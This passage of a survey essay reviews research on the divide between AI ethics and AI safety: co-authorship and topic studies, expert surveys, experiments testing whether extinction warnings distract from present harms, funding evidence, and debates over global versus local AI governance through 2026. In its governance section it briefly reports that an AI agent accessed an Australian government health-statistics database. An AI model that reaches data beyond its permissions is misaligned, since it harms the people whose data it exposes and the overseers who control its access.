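The scores are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group. Their initial agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons wherever they had differed and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them, so the final figures are not an independent check.

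They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model classified as disengaged. If one in every hundred papers with that label were actually confrontational, there would be about 34 more confrontational papers, which would double their number. They would still make up less than 2 percent of all papers, so even with a fairly large error, disengagement would be common and confrontation rare.

That contrast applies to research papers. The study leaves out social media and the online forums where many safety researchers argue, and the dispute over the pause letter took place largely in the press and on social media. A few people may be arguing in public while thousands of others publish without mentioning the other field.

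### What safety papers are about

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found that hardly any conference papers deal with catastrophe, though many safety papers should if safety researchers were the long-term camp. The study used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It identified 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025.

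Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Another 72 percent were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Most of this work studies existing models, so on the dimension of capabilities it belongs with short-term concerns. Some authors may be motivated by fear of superintelligence without saying so in an abstract. The sample also leaves out preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work, so 1.3 percent is not an estimate for the whole field.

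Silva and Oduro mainly asked whose harms appear in this research. Only 11.3 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics abstracts. They did not count references to catastrophic risk or "harmful content" alone. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. In several studies, researchers have found that toxicity filters and other measures against harmful output disadvantage speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem, even though the measures are safety tools.

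Silva and Oduro interpret the results through the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he represented all of humanity. On this reading, whether researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it. The counts are consistent with this but could have other explanations. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the coding rules guarantee part of the result by putting most work on social bias in the ethics category. Only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the categories. Still, technical abstracts tend to describe what a model does and leave out everyone it might affect, including the victims of a catastrophe.

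These results, together with the word counts in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, suggest that the fields differ more clearly in what they study than in their time horizons. Ethics papers concentrate on people and institutions, while safety papers concentrate on how models behave. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions and whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, but they usually approach these problems differently.

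Researchers also define AI safety differently. Silva and Oduro compared their own labels for 4,317 papers with those Roytburg and Miller had assigned. The two studies agreed on 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled ethics, but on only 27 percent of those they had labeled safety. Roytburg and Miller had counted general work on reliability as safety, while Silva and Oduro put it in a separate category. Changing the definition of safety would change who belongs to each group, and so could change the homophily figures.

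### What people actually disagree about

Moral disagreements, such as how much future lives should count, could keep the two sides apart however AI develops. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found in *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, that values explain little of the disagreement over existential risk, at least on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into five kinds of premises: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for the premises on which the two arguments differed.

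On existential risk, 40 percent of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts and 11 percent about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks nobody would get a second chance after a failure. Forecasts accounted for a larger share of the basic disagreements about jobs, at 48 percent.

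This result is encouraging for those who hope evidence will narrow the dispute, but it comes from comparing optimists with pessimists rather than ethics researchers with safety researchers. The method also looks for incompatible claims about the same topic. A researcher who wants governments to address biased policing before extinction risk may still accept every claim about extinction. The method could therefore miss most disputes over priorities, which were central to the reaction against the pause letter.

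Surveys also find that researchers disagree about how the technology works. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. But 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. That overlap is hard to reconcile with a division into two camps. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, so these proportions may not hold for AI experts in general.

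*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) found that 77 of 93 safety and ethics researchers identified with more than one research area. The survey grouped them by discipline instead of by whether they worked on safety or ethics, and the disciplines largely agreed on how serious four scenarios were, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. They differed more over method, with technical researchers seeing less advantage in studies with human participants than social researchers did. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so they probably found more overlap than there is elsewhere.

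Experts can also rank both kinds of concern on one scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the same five years and let them revise their answers after seeing those of others. The five most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. These don't all fall on one side of the division between present harms and distant catastrophe. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations carried on as usual, although the definition of catastrophic included any financial loss of more than $100 billion.

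### From research communities to governance

Roytburg and Miller argue that the split among researchers carries over into policy. For example, they say that the International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not engage with catastrophic risks. They did not analyse either document systematically, and their description of the safety report is open to dispute, since Saeri and colleagues say it covers threats from algorithmic bias to loss of control.

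Company policy offers a closer link. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most don't treat discrimination as a trigger for safeguards. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. But Silva and Oduro took their definition of AI safety partly from such frameworks, so some of the resemblance between the frameworks and the safety papers follows from that definition. The resemblance also can't show whether researchers influenced the companies, companies influenced the researchers, or both responded to the same funders and governments.

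Co-authorship data can't show whom governments consult. An official could appoint advisers from both fields who had never written a paper together, and two frequent co-authors could give opposite advice.

A lack of communication between the fields could still matter if an agency relied on only one of them. If it asked only safety specialists to review a toxicity filter, for example, they might approve one that wrongly blocks African American English, a kind of problem that researchers have been documenting at AI conferences since at least 2020.

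## Whether attention to long-term risk crowds out present harms

Many AI ethics researchers think that talk of existential risk does damage by drawing attention away from people whom AI already harms. Kate Crawford made an early version of this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, in 2016. It became common in the spring of 2023, after the pause letter and a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's signatories included leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies.

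### The distraction argument

The argument needs four premises:

1. Attention to AI is limited.
2. Talk of existential risk takes a share of it.
3. That share comes from present harms and not from somewhere else.
4. Policy follows attention, so present harms end up with weaker laws, less money and fewer staff.

The journal *Nature* endorsed the crowding-out argument in a June 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes and criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors called existential risk narratives fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that they also feared such talk would fuel an AI race between countries and let a narrow group of technology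 executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender argued this more fiercely in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. In their view, corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their main political example is the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they considered toothless. They made a strong case that present harms are serious, but didn't compare how much time regulators spent on them before and after the extinction warnings.

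Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, explain how concern about extinction could distract from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention concentrates on a few topics. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which societies spend little on preventing because more likely problems need the money.

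Richards and colleagues also describe a harm that would occur even if attention were unlimited, because remedies for different risks can conflict. A rule against releasing powerful models openly might make sense for preventing a loss of control, but it could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. They do not want research on existential risk to stop, but they object to making it a global priority. They concede that talk of rogue AI could usefully draw policymakers and the public to AI safety.

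### Whether the talk serves AI companies

A harsher version of the argument is that AI companies benefit from the distraction, and perhaps intend it. *Nature*'s editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of 1953, who responded to unfavourable science by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks.

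The charge of distraction spread again in 2026 as company leaders' warnings grew more dire. In May, Bender told the BBC that companies were drawing attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objected that framing the choice as AI apocalypse or AI redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argued that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's power.

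In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects three versions of the claim that companies exaggerate the danger of AI for their own benefit. Companies might do so to make their products look powerful, to keep newspapers off topics such as plagiarism and water use, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI. But in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Several company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

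Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down risks, and that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. They also doubt that talk of extinction drove the investment boom. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT six months before the extinction statement is a simpler explanation.

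These replies make a coordinated deception unlikely. They are a weaker answer to Serazio's point, since a sincere warning can still impress investors. The critics' accounts of what companies want are also in tension. Shutting out competitors requires strict regulation, whereas *Nature* feared that regulation would be too weak. A company could want both licences for the most powerful models and no new duties for hiring software, but critics would have to show this from its lobbying on each kind of rule.

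### The mirror claim

If attention is limited, a focus on present harms could equally draw it away from work on severe risks. The mathematician Olle Häggström expected to find the two sides making matching accusations when he began *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The nearest equivalents from AI safety were occasional snide remarks and comparisons such as Geoffrey Hinton's. Hinton called the prospect of machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias, but said that bias needed urgent attention too. Häggström says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, and he relied on reading and conversation rather than a count.

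The reverse claim, that attention to present harms crowds out work on long-term risk, appears in online discussion among people worried about extinction. Some argue that fixing present failures one at a time uses up money and talent that alignment research needs, and lets the development of dangerous systems continue. Others complain that the association with AI ethics has made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration. The first complaint rests on the same four premises with the topics exchanged, so its proponents have to show that the money and talent would otherwise have gone to alignment. The second doesn't depend on limited attention, since an official with plenty of time for AI risk could still dismiss a proposal because of who seems to be behind it.

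### Share and level

Both sides often switch between two meanings of "less attention", a smaller share and a smaller amount. Suppose newspapers give present harms 80 units of attention one year and 120 the next, while existential risk goes from 20 to 80. The share of attention that goes to present harms has fallen from 80 percent to 60 percent, but the amount has risen by half.

In this example, an ethics researcher who says their field's share of attention fell and a safety researcher who says attention to both fields grew are both right. The premise that existential risk takes a growing share of attention is true whenever that topic grows faster than the rest, so it doesn't imply that present harms get less attention than before.

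Even the amount of coverage doesn't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. If present harms would otherwise have received 150 units in the second year, the warnings reduced their coverage by 30 units, even though it grew from the first year. If coverage would have stayed at 80, the warnings may have added 40. Häggström describes the same two possibilities in terms of resources. The two fields may compete for a fixed pool, or attention to one may enlarge the pool for both. Deciding between these possibilities requires an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings, which an experiment can provide by keeping some people from seeing them.

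### What alarming headlines do to public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February, Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. Each of the 10,800 participants took part in only one study. Before collecting the data, Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, including the distraction hypothesis.

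Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

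The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis held for individuals, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table gives the change relative to people who read no headlines. The adjusted p-value allows for the number of tests, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

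| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The fall did not recur in Study 3. Judging by the unadjusted p-value there (0.45), the effect in Study 3 plausibly lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

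The two impact estimates still differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while participants in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might contribute to the gap. The safest reading is that existential headlines don't generally reduce concern about present harms, though it is unclear whether they can make those harms seem less weighty in certain settings. Hoes was similarly cautious in UZH News, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

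Participants in every group of Study 3 also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, so they were harder to distract from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners' messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. Messages that hold people's attention poorly are unlikely to displace their worries about jobs or fraud.

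Häggström mentions an earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023) in which people who first read about AI safety concerns more strongly supported addressing problems in AI ethics. This result is consistent with the increases in Study 1 and suggests that a frightening story about one danger of AI can make its other dangers more believable.

An important limitation of these ratings as a test of crowding out is that someone can give every risk a nine out of ten without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, which come closer to measuring each risk's share of attention, but their published analysis concentrates on the ratings. They also compared existential headlines with no headlines at all. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, leaving readers unaware of the arrest.

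The article also doesn't report whether attention to immediate risks reduces concern about long-term ones, although the group that read about immediate risks would have allowed that test. Study 2 measured support for AI governance and policies too, but the article gives no estimate for that outcome. Its finding is therefore about what people think of the risks, not what they want governments to do.

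### Whether worry is a finite pool

Psychologists studied a similar question before the dispute over AI began. Elke Weber and others proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so when concern about one danger rises, concern about others falls. The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of this idea because it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen and colleagues compared the answers of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about climate change had declined.

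Sisco and colleagues (2023) distinguished worry from attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*. As people's attention to the pandemic rose, their attention to climate change fell. But greater worry about the pandemic was not associated with less worry about climate change. People seem able to worry about several threats at once while reading and talking about only a few.

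The first premise of the distraction argument therefore holds for attention, at least in the short run, but is doubtful for worry. It is uncertain how far the pandemic findings apply to AI. A newspaper's science desk had to choose between covering climate change and covering the virus, but bias and loss of control are both stories about AI, so an editor who hires an AI reporter to cover one will probably get more coverage of the other.

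### Money, staff and legislative time

Institutions could give present harms less attention even if the public stayed just as concerned about them. A voter can become more afraid of extinction without worrying less about biased hiring, but an agency has to divide a fixed staff, and a parliamentary committee has to divide its hearing days. Officials can make these decisions without consulting public opinion. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He distinguished individual opinion from the coalitions that influence policy, and thought the feared distraction had not happened in either. He said AI safety and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other's work while refusing to cooperate.

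The most direct evidence on institutions is a late 2023 review by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side. The review compared the period before the surge of extinction warnings in spring 2023 with the months after it. The main American policy of the period was Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the risks of advanced models. Joy Buolamwini had warned that month that playing down existing harms would divert resources and legislators' attention, but she praised the order as comprehensive.

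Britain's AI Safety Summit fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if those processes have comparable money and political backing, but the summit's agenda isn't evidence either way.

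Funding rose for the ethics organisations that Grunewald examined. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, without saying over what period. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings.

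Grunewald also analysed Google searches with a statistical model that tried to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. Most of the estimated effects on ethics topics were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of interest in existential risk, while interest in copyright fell by the same amount. Searches for copyright still rose by 1.3 standard deviations over the period, so if the model is right, interest in existential risk slowed that growth, an effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss. Grunewald admits that the model probably leaves out other causes.

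The review's findings make it very unlikely that support for addressing present harms collapsed in 2023. They can't rule out a smaller loss, and they cover only the first months after the warnings. Häggström considers the review preliminary, though he thinks it points clearly to a net gain for AI ethics that year. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on it when they call the distraction argument largely unsupported, so their verdict is only partly independent evidence. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

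President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, after a change of government. This removed its provisions on bias as well as those on advanced models, so it is hard to describe as a case of existential risk crowding out present harms. A few institutions have since changed their mandates in ways that are more relevant to the hypothesis. But counts of funding, staff and hearings from 2022 to 2026 would update the evidence better than any single decision, particularly if they separated new money from redirected money.

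Critics such as AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, still contend that work inspired by artificial general intelligence and longtermism receives "outsized resources". Even if this is true, the money may not have come from AI ethics, since a donor worried about extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research. The premise that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms is the weakest of the four, because neither the experiments nor Grunewald's figures show it happening in general. It is most plausible where the total available is fixed in advance, as with a summit's agenda or an agency's staff.

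### Whether policy follows attention

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that catastrophic narratives are already turning into policy. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often speaks about existential risk, became chair of a working group on the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for very powerful models and made their developers legally liable.

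These cases show that people who worry about existential risk have gained access to policymakers, but not that anyone dropped a measure on present harms as a result. Bareis and colleagues systematically reviewed 81 academic papers, not budgets or legislative records, and some of their political examples are questionable. For instance, they credit Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he rejects the regulation that people who fear extinction usually want.

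SB 1047 is a poor example of long-term risk distracting from present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because its focus on the largest models overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised ones. The same year he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. A bill on catastrophic risk can fail despite enormous publicity, while measures on present harms pass with much less. Political parties in Europe and the United States were also slow to add AI to their platforms as media coverage grew. Attention makes an issue more likely to reach lawmakers, but lobbying and cost can decide what they do about it.

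Even proof of crowding out would not settle whether it was a mistake. That depends partly on how likely a disaster must be before it deserves attention, and Baum's futurists and presentists also differ on this. Price thinks even a very low probability is enough. He suggests that the acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher than roughly the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. He still wants a community that works on both long-term and present risks. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. Price answers that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

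That answer is a good reply to *Nature*'s dismissal of the subject, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide a budget, which also depends on how tractable each problem is. If a city spent an extra million dollars auditing its police software, it might free people from wrongful suspicion within a year. The same sum might add little to a laboratory's research on loss of control, or it might pay for the test that reveals a serious flaw.

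## Global versus local governance

A city can decide on its own to audit its police software, but it has much less power over the company that wrote it, which may be in another country. National governments face the same problem. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can secure its databases and restrict how people there use such agents, but it can't easily change how OpenAI tests them in the United States.

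People who argue for global or local rules often merge three questions: how far a harm spreads, which level of government has authority over it, and whose values the rules reflect. Faulty benefits software may harm people in only one city, while a stolen model that can break into computer networks is dangerous everywhere. Authority depends on law and on where the developers, data centres and users are, so it often doesn't match the spread of the harm. Even a treaty that nearly every country signs can mainly reflect the values of the few governments that drafted it.

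People can therefore agree on one question and disagree on the others. Someone may accept that AI-run cyberattacks cross borders and still want each country to write its own rules, because they distrust whoever would run a global body.

### The case for and against one central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of other international institutions and discuss six considerations. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is much less so.

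Political power is one reason to centralise AI governance, since a central authority could resolve conflicts between rules. Environmental law has no such authority. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged countries to adopt hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree to correct this. The WTO, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The danger of centralisation is that a strong AI body could likewise discourage useful rules elsewhere.

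Centralisation can also save money and make it easier to take part. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements have led to "treaty congestion", in which countries have to attend meetings and write reports for each agreement. Poorer countries and campaign groups find this hardest to afford. In AI, each body also has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce.

The main drawback of global governance is slowness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and involved 125 parties, took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 percent, nearly twice the time between ChatGPT's release and December 2026. A central body can also be hard to reform once it exists. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty changing how it made rules in the 1990s. Lobbyists may find one institution easier to capture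 than ten, although having ten favours rich companies over small charities, which can't lobby them all.

An international body that wants many members usually has to ask less of them. Negotiators gave the 2015 Paris climate agreement few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. Powerful states might accept at least some limits if treaties were narrower. For autonomous weapons, one treaty could cover testing and another liability.

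Forum shopping, in which governments choose whichever body suits them, can help or hinder. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums and won the Ottawa Treaty, which banned the weapons.

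The last consideration is policy coordination. A central body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes adjust to one another without central direction. For example, the main postwar trade agreement and many regional deals eventually merged into the WTO, though this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. Until governments decide whether to create one, they want researchers to monitor whether existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps. Their precedents are not a systematic sample, so they show that each effect can happen but not how often. Cihon and colleagues also warn that the real obstacle may be geopolitical. The WTO's strength, for example, may simply have reflected the power of the United States, which backed it. If the leading AI powers refuse to accept limits, a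 new institution alone will not change their minds.

### International institutions in late 2026

The UN General Assembly has created two AI bodies with broad membership but little power. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence for governments. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covered seven areas, including economic effects, security, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The other, the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that the forces driving AI forward would not be the ones to deliver its benefits.

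The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others compare their approaches. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found deep differences between the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. These omissions indicate what the governments chose to emphasise, though they don't prove that the governments reject those ideas. Access to AI technology was the most consistent theme.

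The Dialogue's co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the next co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to hold consultations between governments on a set of "common understandings". The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

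China has meanwhile set up a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see it as part of an attempt to build alternative institutions. Cihon and colleagues describe creating a new venue as a form of forum shopping.

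The United States publicly rejects global governance of AI. In February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He repeated the warning in September at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Three days later, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as one outcome of a summit between their leaders. A State Department official had also seen "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States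 therefore seems to object to international bodies that set general rules, but not to every agreement between governments.

Some writers think governments should stop expecting a single global system of AI governance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* points out that the EU, China, American states and dozens of other countries are already writing incompatible rules. It argues that governance will increasingly develop where people use the technology, such as banks making credit decisions, drug laboratories and city governments. This is a good argument about AI adoption, since a credit-scoring system and a diagnostic tool do need different rules. It is weaker for an agent that breaks into a database in another country, because the people it harms may have no connection to its developer or user.

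Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the "patchwork" of standards can itself cause harm across borders and that a central coordinating body could help. A speaker in a United Nations transcript made a less ambitious proposal, asking for "minimum practical compatibility" in areas such as testing, risk categories and incident reports. Under this proposal, Kenya and Brazil could set different penalties for the same failure but describe it in a form that regulators in both countries could use.

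### Local rules for models built elsewhere

In 2020 the governance researchers Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane introduced the term "AI localism" for AI rules made by cities and other local bodies. Local officials can see how a system affects residents, who can vote them out. A city can often act before a national parliament, and other cities can learn from its mistakes. In 2019, for example, San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, while Congress had passed no comparable law.

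San Francisco's ban also shows how easily people can get around a local rule. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's officers had asked other police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. A city's ban applies only to its own staff, so a neighbouring force can still buy the tool.

New York City went further by regulating private employers. Since 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, and the law is hard to enforce.

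A city has the least power over an AI model developed elsewhere. It can refuse to buy the model, restrict its use or impose duties on local firms that deploy it. It usually can't inspect the training data, require the developer to protect the model from theft, or stop the developer from releasing it in another country. A large buyer may be able to negotiate access for auditors, but a developer can stop selling to a small town that asks for too much.

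Local knowledge is valuable even where local authority is weak. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) cites research which found that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure and languages differ. A Nigerian institute could find that a model's safeguards fail in Hausa even if Nigeria had no legal power over the developer, but someone with that power would have to act on the result.

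### What regional and African documents emphasise

In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that most of the world is not choosing between American, Chinese and European models of governance. Their team at Cambridge collected 327 official documents on AI, dated 2015 to 2024, from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the G20. The researchers used a language model to help code the themes, checked quotations by hand, developed the themes further and mapped the connections between them.

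The table gives the number of mentions for five themes where they rank among an organisation's 15 most frequent.

| Theme | APEC (72 documents) | ASEAN (85) | African Union (99) | G20 (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital transformation | 44 | 27 | 66 | 29 |
| Education and skills | 17 | 29 | 32 | 19 |
| Climate and environment | 24 | 21 | 19 | 22 |
| Gender equality | 21 | 13 | 30 | 27 |
| AI risks | Outside top 15 | Outside top 15 | 19 | 14 |

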